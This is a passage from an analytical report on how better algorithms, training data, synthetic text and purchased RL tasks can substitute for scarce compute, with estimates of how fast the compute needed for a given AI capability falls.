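The 24-fold loss in the embargo example also depends on the baseline. Measured against other Transformers, the developer's loss is only tenfold, though its model performs equally badly either way. Whichever baseline is used, the switch to Transformers made performance more sensitive to compute. A hundredfold compute shortage raised reducible loss by 36 percent before the switch and by 53 percent after it.

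For an actor denied chips, the useful comparison is between new algorithms and the methods it already uses, at the amount of compute it has. Rates of progress that researchers infer from ever larger models are of little help in making this comparison. Many such studies assume that gains are the same at every scale, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does so explicitly because there was not enough data to test the assumption.

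### Compute-dependent and compute-independent advances

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, had already proposed a similar division between compute-independent advances and compute-dependent ones, which may even hurt performance at low compute. From published results, they estimated a gain of 20 to 50 for the Transformer and 7 to 11 for mixture of experts, both of which they class as compute-dependent. The compute-independent advances they reviewed each gave a gain of less than 2.

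They also trained versions of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Each run lasted 50,000 steps. The gain is the number of steps the standard model needed to reach a given loss, divided by the number the modified model needed.

| Change to the model | Their classification | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation (rescaling signals) | independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
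| Rotary encoding of word order | independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention (faster use of chip memory) | independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention (shares stored data within attention) | dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (skips some earlier tokens) | dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The compute-dependent changes did harm in the smaller model and almost none in the larger one, as Sanderson and colleagues had predicted. But the gain never rose above 1, so the experiment can't show that these changes help at larger scales. The supposedly compute-independent changes lost about half their combined value when the model roughly doubled in size. If that trend is real, these methods have a negative γ and favour actors with few chips.

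However, two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, and none of the runs continued until the model stopped improving. The table also lists a gain of 0.96 for sparse attention in the larger model, which is hard to explain. Sparse attention finished with a lower loss than the standard version in that model, so by the paper's definition the gain should be at least 1.

DeepSeek-V3 is the best-known example of algorithms making up for a shortage of chips. Its training took 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on faster H100s. Sanderson and colleagues judge Llama's performance comparable or worse. They estimate a roughly 11-fold gain in compute efficiency from this comparison, but note that the chips differed and that DeepSeek changed many things at once.

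DeepSeek's published techniques include mixture of experts, a form of attention that stores compressed data, and arithmetic with fewer digits. Josephson (2025), a co-author of the study, points out in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the most important of these work best at scale. This makes V3 weaker evidence that algorithms can substitute for compute than it first appears. DeepSeek had fewer and slower chips than its American rivals, but its training run of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP was still large enough for these methods to work well. A developer with a thousandth of that compute could not count on an 11-fold saving from the same techniques.

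Josephson concludes that export controls slow the discovery of the most valuable algorithms without stopping progress. Tom Davidson, who led the paper that introduced the compute-equivalent gain, objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithms have kept improving even though very few runs take place at the frontier. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now takes dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more than most independent researchers can use. Sanderson and colleagues add that companies with plenty of chips can also test more compute-independent ideas, so they may find those first too.

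### How far the small runs can be trusted

The case for scale-dependence relies heavily on one extrapolation. The largest LSTM runs used about 10^17 FLOP, and Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves about five orders of magnitude beyond that. The total gain, which they put at 3,360-fold, would fall to 485-fold if the gap between the two exponents were 25 percent smaller and rise to 35,860-fold if it were 25 percent larger. In either case, the two scale-dependent changes would still account for most of the gain.

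The LSTM's exponent is also less certain than the Transformer's. The team searched for good learning rates in the same way for each architecture, but researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so better settings could narrow the gap. Similarly, researchers long considered stochastic gradient descent much worse than Adam for training Transformers, until a 2025 paper reported settings that nearly closed the gap. The true gap between the LSTM and the Transformer could also be wider than measured, because the runs used passages of only 128 tokens, and Kaplan and colleagues attributed much of the Transformer's advantage to its use of long contexts.

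Anson Ho, lead author of the 22,000-fold estimate, largely accepts the argument in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). He mainly objects to the extrapolation, because how strongly algorithmic gains depend on scale might itself change with scale. He also notes that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do.

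Gundlach and colleagues' study covers progress only up to 2023. A commenter on Byrnes's essay listed more than a dozen later techniques from DeepSeek and the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi models that the team had not tested, and credited one of them, the Muon optimiser, with a roughly twofold gain. A co-author replied that the team knew of these techniques but had set out to explain progress only up to that year. After such comments, Byrnes revised his estimate, and he now puts the gain from core training algorithms since 2018, excluding the Transformer itself, at up to 10-fold, or about 30 percent a year.

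The constant factor of 2 for mixture of experts is probably too low for large runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies of newer designs with many small experts. One estimates a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP, and the other a twentyfold gain at 10^20 FLOP. In both, the gain grows with compute. The estimates differ widely, but both suggest that Gundlach and colleagues understated the role of scale.

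### Larger experiments from 2026

More recent experiments avoid some of these problems, though they test newer designs rather than repeating the LSTM comparison. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) started with a shallow Transformer and added layers during training, reasoning that a network learns simple patterns first and needs its full depth only later. They worked out separate training settings for each architecture at each scale so that poor tuning would not distort the comparison.

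Adding layers during training cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.55 compared with a standard Transformer at 10^20 FLOP, and by 1.8 at 1.2 × 10^21. The largest model, with 7.4 billion parameters, used eight times as much compute as any run used to fit the curve, and its result still matched the prediction. Chen and colleagues project a saving of 2.7 at 10^25 FLOP. These figures imply a γ of only about 0.05, so a developer with a hundred times its rival's compute would get a saving about a quarter larger than its rival's. For the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, the same hundredfold difference made the saving six times as large.

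*SMELT* (2026) tested a different idea at a larger scale, passing each token through the same layers of a mixture-of-experts model several times. It compared matched pairs of models with up to 54 billion parameters, and the looped version reached a lower loss at similar compute in all 16 configurations. Chen and colleagues cite work on this kind of model as showing savings that grow with scale, but in their own experiments, reusing layers was not enough to produce that growth.

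Some gains therefore do depend on scale well above the range of the original experiments, but Chen and colleagues note that constant gains are more common. For example, they cite results showing that Muon improves efficiency by 40 percent at every scale tested. An actor short of chips can get the full benefit of gains like that.

In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, programmers try to train a model with about 124 million parameters to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100s. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) uses the competition's records to estimate that, with the data held fixed, a model of GPT-2's type needed about 30 times less compute in 2026 than in 2019, a 1.6-fold improvement per year. The techniques helped about equally at 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, though slightly more in the smaller models.

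At that pace, better algorithms would make up for a tenfold cut in compute in just under five years, although everyone else could use them too. Gundlach also found that the speedrun implies a 6.8-fold gain between 2019 and 2023, while his team's experiments predict only a 2.9-fold gain. Some of the difference may come from tricks that work only at this size or in this contest. But he thinks the experiments probably also missed some real innovations. If so, small developers have gained more from algorithms than the original paper suggests.

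### Forethought's reading

Forethought uses an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper to consider what would have happened if compute had stopped growing. According to a *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, that version put the total efficiency gain at about 21,400-fold at 2025 compute budgets, with 91 percent of it from the two scale-dependent changes. With compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP, its estimate falls to 155-fold, efficiency doubles every 13 months instead of every 7, and nearly all of the progress comes from the switch to Transformers.

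Forethought concludes that a cap on the size of training runs would hold up better than many people assume, because better algorithms would erode it more slowly, and that there would be less need to restrict research as well. Restricting algorithms while compute keeps growing would work badly, because methods that depend on scale become more obvious as runs get larger. Even a clumsy Transformer might beat an LSTM 100-fold today, so researchers would have been unlikely to overlook it for long.

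Forethought also notes that this reasoning could fail if each level of compute makes a new set of algorithms worth using. Results from smaller scales would then be weak evidence of what researchers could find at today's scale once they stopped growing their models and searched thoroughly. A compute cap set at a high level might therefore still leave room for a lot of algorithmic progress.

These estimates concern pre-training loss, but much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers. Forethought suspects that gains from reinforcement learning also depend on scale, because a model has to solve some problems by itself before it can learn from its successes, and small models stop improving much earlier. Nobody has yet measured how the compute-equivalent gain from reinforcement learning changes with scale.

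## Training experiments on data: selection, repetition and synthetic text

Known algorithms account for only part of the measured progress in software, and Anson Ho suspects that better data accounts for much of the recent improvement in models. The scaling laws are consistent with this, because better text, unlike more text, can make up for a shortage of chips. Researchers measure how much better text helps by keeping the training method fixed and changing only the text.

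### What better text is worth

An experiment from September 2026 compared the gains from newer training text with the gains from newer model recipes. For each year from 2019 to 2025, it used one openly published recipe, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and one public collection of text. The oldest collection, OpenWebText, holds about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, draws on far more of the web and uses a classifier to pick out documents likely to improve a model. The experiment trained models on combinations of recipe and text with 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP and tested them on ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, the compute-equivalent gain was 12.0 from the newer text and 3.7 from the newer recipe. On these tests, a developer that lost nine tenths of its chips could have made up the loss by switching from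 the 2019 text to the 2025 text.

The two effects were also close to additive. At 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP, adding a fixed number of points for the recipe and a fixed number for the text explains 88 percent of the variance in scores. Better text therefore helped old recipes about as much as new ones, so a developer can benefit from the latest text without the latest architecture. If scores rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, adding points would be equivalent to multiplying compute-equivalent gains, and the two improvements together would match about a 44-fold increase in compute. The measured joint gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, which is not much more than the text achieved alone. An actor short of chips therefore can't count on multiplying the two gains. The additivity test used a single compute budget, so it doesn't show how well either improvement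 replaces chips at other scales.

The experimenters expect the gain from data to shrink in larger models. Poor text takes up capacity that a small model needs for useful patterns, while a large model can absorb a lot of it and still learn from the good text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, and developers now train on so much that they might have to repeat a small collection dozens of times. The experiment probably understates the value of algorithms too, since many of the most important ones keep very large training runs stable or make them affordable, and the experiment's 10^19 FLOP is about a millionth of what DeepSeek used for V4-Pro.

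One AI researcher argued in August 2025 that most "algorithmic" progress is progress in data. His main example was Qwen3, a Chinese model series with nearly the same architecture and training set-up as Meta's Llama 2 but far better results. He attributed the difference to training text that developers chose or generated to resemble the tasks they test, and he guessed that Llama 2 is still better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008. He argued from experience in the field and gave no measurements. If he is right, better data greatly improves the skills developers aim for but does little for other skills or makes them worse.

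Other estimates of the gain from data are lower. Gundlach and colleagues found published estimates of up to a threefold gain from data selection but considered them too uncertain to include in their total. Chen and colleagues project that a model trained on FineWeb, a large collection of web text, needs 1.5 to 1.6 times as much compute as one trained on its educational subset, FineWeb-Edu, to reach the same benchmark scores. Their method of adding layers during training helped about equally on both collections, which is further evidence that gains from algorithms and data are largely independent.

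In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) ran the most systematic comparison of text collections. They fixed the training code and settings at five scales and started from 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. After removing spam and duplicates, they used a simple classifier to keep the tenth of the remaining documents that most resembled helpful answers and explanations. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 140 billion tokens of this filtered text scored 38.3 on the MMLU exam, while the same model trained on 280 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu scored 37.3. So even between two carefully filtered collections, the choice was worth slightly more than a doubling of training compute on this exam.

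Li and colleagues also report a much larger saving in compute. Their model, trained on 2.6 trillion tokens, scored 63.7 on MMLU, close to the 66.2 of Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 6.6 times less compute. But Meta had trained its small model far beyond the compute-optimal point, where extra tokens improve a model little. According to the refitted Chinchilla formula, a developer that could also enlarge its model would need only about 2.5 times the compute of a run the size of Li's to reach the loss predicted for a run the size of Meta's.

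Good training text is fairly easy to recognise in small experiments, unlike algorithms whose benefits depend on scale. Li and colleagues tested ten ways of preparing data at several model sizes. Results at 1.4 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.96 with results at 7 billion, and results at 412 million had a correlation of 0.84. A run at the smallest size takes 26 hours on a single H100, compared with 3,700 hours for a 7-billion-parameter run. A laboratory with few chips can therefore do useful research on data. It can also download a dataset that someone else has filtered.

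### Filtering pays most where compute is scarce

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested whether developers with enough compute need to filter their training data. They trained models on 670 million tokens of raw Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it, repeating the text for as long as that improved results. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better on four of the five filtered versions than on the raw text, with no sign that the gap would close. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did best on the raw text. Large models even benefited when the researchers added documents with randomly shuffled words.

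Mohri and colleagues estimate that, for the full 240 trillion tokens, raw text would overtake a standard filtered version at around 10^30 FLOP, about 100,000 times the compute used for V4-Pro. This is a long extrapolation from samples of at most 10 billion tokens, but it suggests that filtering should keep helping everyone for some time. Filtering helps most where compute is scarce, so its γ in the formula m(C) = kC^γ is negative.

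Running out of filtered text is not yet a serious obstacle either. The collection that Li and colleagues built holds 3.8 trillion tokens, so a run as long as V4-Pro's would pass through it almost nine times. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) found in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* that up to ten passes through a strictly filtered collection can beat a single pass through a collection ten times larger, provided developers adjust the training settings. The result held across several orders of magnitude of compute.

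### Using compute to stretch scarce text

A developer with plenty of chips and too little text has the opposite problem. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, to find out how much repeated text is worth. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that passed four times through 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5 percent higher than one that saw 178 billion different tokens. They replaced the number of training tokens in the Chinchilla formula with an effective number:

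D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a constant, which "Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" estimates at about 15. By that estimate, repeating a text any number of times helps training no more than fresh text about 16 times as long would.

| Passes through the text, and compute for a model of fixed size | Worth in fresh text, relative to one pass |
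|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 14.9 |
| 100 | 16.0 |

The last two rows are optimistic, because the formula assumes that repetition never does harm. A model eventually memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting other text. In the experiments, the loss of models trained for 44 passes rose partway through training. Before that point, a developer willing to use compute inefficiently can lower the loss a lot with a small dataset. With 100 million tokens, the best model had less than half the loss of the model trained according to Chinchilla's rule, but used roughly 7,000 times the compute.

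In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how low the loss could go with unlimited compute. They note that each year the stock of web text grows by about 3 percent, while the compute used for pre-training grows fourfold. They trained every model on the same 200 million tokens. With standard methods, the best loss was about 3.75, and further passes or parameters made it worse. They first increased weight decay, which pulls a model's parameters towards zero and so discourages memorisation. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. Loss then kept falling towards an estimated limit of 3.43 as models grew. Training several models separately and averaging their predictions, a technique called ensembling, lowered the estimated limit to 3.17. Standard methods would need 5.17 times as much text to match this.

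Those limits are extrapolations to infinite compute. The best ensemble the researchers trained had five models of 1.4 billion parameters each and performed as well as if it had been trained on 3.75 times as much text. If each model made 16 passes over the text, as their settings suggest, training the ensemble took about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 11,000 times the compute Chinchilla's rule would give for the same text. Running five models for every query would also take a lot of compute. The researchers therefore trained a single model on text generated by an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83 percent of the improvement while needing an eighth of the compute to run.

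Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, later showed the same pattern at another scale, where earlier recipes for repeated text can give worse models as compute grows because they keep settings such as weight decay constant. On 100 million tokens, the older recipe reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at 10^19 FLOP. Adjusting the settings to the model's size and number of passes, and adding ensembles, lowered the loss to 3.27 with the same compute and to just under 3.20 with ten times as much.

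Repetition and ensembling mainly help developers with many chips. If leading companies ran out of useful text, these methods would let them keep improving their models by using more chips, though inefficiently. A developer without enough computing power for even one pass through the good text already available gains nothing from them.

Specialised text is an exception, because it can be scarce for everyone. Kim and colleagues continued training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6 percent on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 39.2 percent for one model trained in the usual way on 73 billion tokens. Slightly more than half of the improvement over standard training on the same 4 billion tokens came from smaller batches and repeated passes, which a developer with few chips could also use. The rest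 came from the ensemble.

### Synthetic text

Developers can also have a model rewrite existing documents, for example as tutorials or lists of questions and answers, and train on the results. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) counts the computation used for rewriting, which earlier scaling studies left out. Each rewritten token takes about four operations per parameter of the rewriting model, two to read the original and two to write the new version. Training on it takes six operations per parameter of the new model. With a 1.7-billion-parameter rewriter, rewriting more than triples the computation per rewritten token for a new model with 500 million parameters, but adds only about 5 percent for one with 22 billion.

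The best share of rewritten text therefore grows with the compute budget. On a broad set of web text, Roberts and colleagues estimate that it rises from under 10 percent at 3 × 10^18 FLOP to 32 percent at 10^22 FLOP. A 22-billion-parameter model they trained with that mixture at the larger budget reached a loss of 0.983 bits per byte, compared with 1.061 for a model trained only on the original web text. It also predicted 10 of 16 kinds of text better than the model that did the rewriting, with about a tenth of that model's training compute, so the rewriting model's ability was not an upper limit on the new model's.

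However, the rewriter had been trained on specialised collections of mathematics and code that were missing from the web text, so part of the gain was a form of distillation. Roberts and colleagues ruled out most of this effect in a second experiment. They started with 5 billion tokens, trained a rewriter of the same size as the final model on one pass through them, and taught it to follow instructions with only 1,000 documents rewritten by a stronger model. At every size up to 3 billion parameters, adding the rewrites beat the best result from repeating the original text. For the largest model, the best share of rewrites in the training data rose from 13 percent when the compute budget equalled three passes through the original text to 71 percent at 24 passes. The budget excluded the compute used to train the rewriter, which would add about a third at three passes and 4 percent at 24.

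Two other studies also found that synthetic text is more worthwhile for larger models. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), each of three kinds of synthetic text lowered loss by at least 0.06 more in a 1.5-billion-parameter model than in a 300-million-parameter one. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) put the total cost of one method at five times that of simple repetition for a 400-million-parameter model and 2.6 times for a 1.1-billion-parameter one.

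But developers with few chips can use synthetic text too. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), a study of more than 1,000 trained models, found that the best share of rephrased text was usually about 30 percent and that generators larger than about 8 billion parameters did not reliably produce better text. *BeyondWeb* (2025) likewise found that small models are good enough for rephrasing, which requires little knowledge of the world. Developers can also share synthetic text, so that others don't need computing power to generate it. Roberts and colleagues took the rewrites for their first experiment from a public collection, although they counted all the computing power used to make them.

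Synthetic text also cannot fully replace human writing. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* found that models trained only on generated textbooks did markedly worse in many subjects, especially when there was little text.

### Buying tasks to practise on

In reinforcement learning, the scarce data is tasks that can be graded reliably. Companies now buy these tasks together with environments, the simulated software in which a model attempts them, such as a copy of a shopping site or a code repository with a failing test. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI's newsletter, report typical prices of $200 to $2,000 per task. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reports that a copy of a website costs about $20,000, though one of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product like Slack.

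The compute needed to train a model on a reinforcement learning (RL) task can cost more than the task itself. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, assume that a model makes 64 attempts at each task and writes 500,000 tokens per attempt. At $15 per million tokens, that costs $480 per task, or $2,400 if the developer uses the task in five training runs. At that rate, a developer that spent $10 million on 10,000 tasks would need $24 million worth of compute to use them. They conclude that data and compute are complements here, because poor tasks waste expensive compute. Their company sells RL environments, so they have an interest in that conclusion. The token price is also what one developer charged its customers, which may be well above the cost of running the chips.

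An actor short of chips can probably buy good tasks if it has the money. SemiAnalysis counts more than 35 companies that sell environments. Vendors often sell the same environment to several customers, and exclusive rights cost four or five times as much. The American vendor Surge reportedly supplies the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai. Buyers can also gain some compute indirectly, because vendors use leading models to generate tasks and judge answers. According to Lawfare, the chief executive of Mercor, another vendor, has confirmed that the company spends more on tokens than on staff.

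The buyer can also save compute by using environments to train on examples of successful attempts instead of for reinforcement learning. One founder told Barber and Denain that trailing laboratories are more interested in this approach than in reinforcement learning, which is hard to run at a large scale. Training on examples can work with a single good one, whereas reinforcement learning needs many attempts so that it can compare successes with failures.

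In *Agent-World* (2026), raising the number of synthetic training environments from zero to about 2,000 increased a model's average score on four tests of tool use from 18.4 to 38.5 percent. Most of the improvement came from the first 500 environments.

### When human expertise runs out

So far, developers have mostly improved data by collecting what people already know. They filter human writing, pay experts for worked examples, and build tasks around software that people have written. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) describes a rough limit to this approach at the quality of the best human work. To go further, AI systems have to construct better examples than any that exist, for instance by thinking for a long time about each one, which uses scarce compute.

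The ceiling affects who can substitute data for chips. A follower whose models are still well below it can keep improving them with human expertise, which takes money and effort but relatively little compute. A leader whose models have passed it has to use chips to generate its best data. Developers would also have to generate data this way for newly invented methods, because people would not yet have written the millions of explanations and programs from which today's models learned current methods.

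Forethought examines whether a shortage of data would stop AI systems from rapidly improving AI software. It expects a slowdown, but would be surprised if the process took more than twice as long. Creating hard problems and checking the answers is usually easier than solving them, so reinforcement learning can already produce data above the human level. Data in many fields has also been approaching that level for some time, and if software progress in those fields hasn't slowed, going beyond it may add little difficulty.

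## Records of released models: how fast the compute needed for a capability falls

Controlled experiments measure one improvement at a time, mostly in small models. A released model combines its developer's improvements in algorithms, data and post-training, so releases can show how fast the compute needed for a capability has fallen in practice. But the record is thin, and researchers interpret it very differently. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates that the compute needed falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. An actor with a tenth of the compute it needs would wait about two years for the requirement to fall to its level at the slowest rate, and about seven months at the fastest.

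### Two ways to measure the fall

The simplest method is to fix a level of performance and track the least training compute that any model has used to reach it. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI did this for image recognition in 2020. They found that by 2019, developers could match the accuracy of AlexNet, a network from 2012, with 44 times less training compute. The compute needed had halved about every 16 months, or fallen 1.7-fold each year.

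The estimated pace depends heavily on which capability level is chosen. Software seems to have contributed little to reaching an easy level, because early models could have done so with a little more compute. It seems to explain nearly all the progress to a hard level, which old methods might need almost unlimited compute to reach. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* showed that the choice of level alone can change the estimated pace by a factor of about ten.

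The alternative is to fit a statistical model to many systems at once. Anson Ho and colleagues did this for language models in 2024 by adding time to the Chinchilla formula:

L = E + A/(N·e^(pt))^α + B/(D·e^(qt))^β

A model trained t years after a reference date performs as if it had e^(pt) times as many parameters and e^(qt) times as much training text as it actually has. Training compute is proportional to the number of parameters (N) times the amount of text (D), so the compute needed for a given loss falls by a factor of e^(p+q) each year.

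They fitted the formula to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated a total gain of about 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues note that raw training compute grew about ten-million-fold over roughly the same period. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the study's halving time as 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, the compute needed for a given capability falls 2.7-fold each year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3.

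### Estimates from recent models

Ho's data end in 2023 and cover only pre-training, so they miss the reasoning models that followed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Ho also led, uses newer models and a broader measure of performance. The researchers took 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks and estimated a single capability number for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. They then related capability to training compute, F:

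capability = k ln F + b

The slope k measures the benefit of more compute, and b measures the quality of the software. Comparing models of different sizes that one developer had trained with the same recipe gave an average k of 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

That figure is sensitive to k, which is in the denominator of an exponent. Only three model families had enough data, all of them versions of Meta's Llama. The estimated annual fall is 5-fold for Llama 1, 4-fold for Llama 2 and 20-fold for Llama 3.1, and the 95 percent intervals together range from 1-fold to 50-fold.

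The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, published the highest of the well-known estimates in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The paper returns to the fixed-level method, using models from 2023 to 2025 and measuring performance with an index of benchmarks from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. At each level of the index, the author fitted a line through the models that had set new records for low training compute. Averaging the lines with subjective weights gives a fall of almost 60-fold a year, while the median line gives 16-fold. The author forecast a fall of about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

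*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) relates the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025 to their training compute, release period and developer. Between the first and last periods, progress shared by all developers raised scores as much as a 7.5-fold increase in training compute would have. The midpoints of those periods are about 19 months apart, so this is about 3.5-fold per year.

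Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the cost of running models rather than the cost of training them. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest market price at the time. Between April 2024 and late 2025, the price of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. To isolate the effect of software, they looked only at models that anyone can download and host, because competition keeps the price of using these models close to the cost of running them. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices, which left a fall of about 3-fold a year.

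This figure is close to the 2.7-fold estimate for training, but the two have different causes. Developers can cut running costs by training a smaller model on more text, which takes more training compute, or by distilling a smaller model from a larger one. Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that distillation explains most of the fall in running costs. An actor short of chips for training therefore can't assume that the training compute it needs will fall as fast as prices do.

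Byrnes also describes a much slower case. In 2019, OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2. A model from Nanochat, an open project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, now matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, about 600 times less. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better data for 8, better learning algorithms for 5 and more efficient use of the chips for 2.5. By these estimates, the gain excluding cheaper hardware is 100-fold in seven years, or 1.9-fold a year.

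After reviewing much of this evidence for Epoch AI in February 2026, Ho estimated software progress at about 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. Unlike his 2024 estimate, this includes post-training, for which there is little public data on compute. He also considered a comparison between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, a 2025 OpenAI model that used about the same training compute and scored much higher on MMLU. That comparison suggests only 2- to 5-fold a year. Ho also found his 10-fold figure hard to reconcile with the longer record, because it implies that DeepSeek-V3 is about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, although their algorithms don't look that different.

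| Estimate | What it covers | Fall per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training compute, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3; 1.5 to 64 with updated data |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Training compute, frontier models | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI | Least training compute at each level, 2023–2025 | 16-fold (median) or 60-fold (weighted) | 2 to 200 around a forecast of 20 |
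| Mertens and colleagues | Progress shared by all developers, 2022–2025 | 3.5-fold | not given |
| Gundlach and colleagues, price data | Cost of running a model, without hardware | 3-fold | 1.5 to 6.8 on one science benchmark |
| Ho, 2026 | Personal judgement, including post-training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

### When software quality and compute go together

The formula that Ho and colleagues used in 2024 assumes that all developers have equally good software in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, showed that this assumption can make the estimated pace much too low or much too high. In a simplified case where only the amount of text limits performance, the formula becomes:

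ln L = ln B − β ln D − βqt − βε

The last term contains ε, which is how far a developer's software is above or below the average for that year. Researchers can't observe ε. They estimate β from how much loss falls with more text, and βq from how much it falls with each year. Dividing βq by β gives q, the pace of progress.

If well-funded companies have both the largest datasets and the best software, some of the benefit of their software will appear in the fit as a benefit of data, so the estimate of β will be too high and the estimated rate of progress too low. The bias could also run the other way, because a company with excellent software can release a leading model without collecting so much data, while a weaker rival has to make up for its software with scale. The fit would then underestimate β and overestimate the rate of progress.

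Whitfill measured the size of the effect in a simulation, using the real dates and dataset sizes from Ho's study. He set true progress at 45 percent a year. With a correlation of 0.5 between dataset size and software quality, the estimate fell to 16.5 percent, and with a correlation of −0.5 it rose to 93 percent. These figures depend on his assumption about how much developers differ.

Some evidence suggests that the 2024 estimate is too high. Training experiments, which hold software constant, give a β of about 0.37, while Ho's study found about 0.04. If selection explains the whole difference, the study overstated the exponential growth rate ninefold. The compute needed would then fall by 10.4 percent a year rather than 2.7-fold, and software would take 21 years to make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument because the two results could differ for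 many other reasons. Ho and colleagues had attributed the difference to the scale of the models they studied, but in 2026 Ho described the objection as "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

Later studies partly avoid the problem. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates k from models that share a recipe, so differences between developers can't distort it. This gives a rate of 6-fold a year. When the same researchers fitted capability to compute and release date across all models at once, they got 20-fold. The error intervals overlap, but a higher figure would be expected if fitting all models together overestimates the rate.

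Mertens and colleagues estimated a separate efficiency level for each major developer. By their estimate, Microsoft's models perform as well as small developers' models would with 60 times as much compute, while DeepSeek's advantage is only 2.3-fold. The assumption of equal software is therefore badly wrong. Even after correcting for each developer's average, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. The bias returns if these remaining differences are related to how much compute a model gets.

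Their result also changes a lot with the sample. For the 61 larger models from major developers, the published coefficients imply a gain of about 51-fold over the period instead of 7.5-fold. For the 61 smaller ones, they imply a 1.7-fold gain, which is statistically indistinguishable from no progress. Scale-dependent improvements would produce this pattern, but with so few models, it could also be due to chance.

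### Few models, hidden teachers and tuned benchmarks

The fixed-level method often fits a line to only a handful of models, so one unusual release can greatly change the result. xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month apart in 2025 and performed similarly, but GPT-5 used about a fifth of the training compute. If compute fell fivefold every month, it would fall 240-million-fold in a year. One capability level in MIRI's analysis gave a fall of 30,000-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* applied the method to ten overlapping ranges of capability and found annual falls between 2-fold and 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold.

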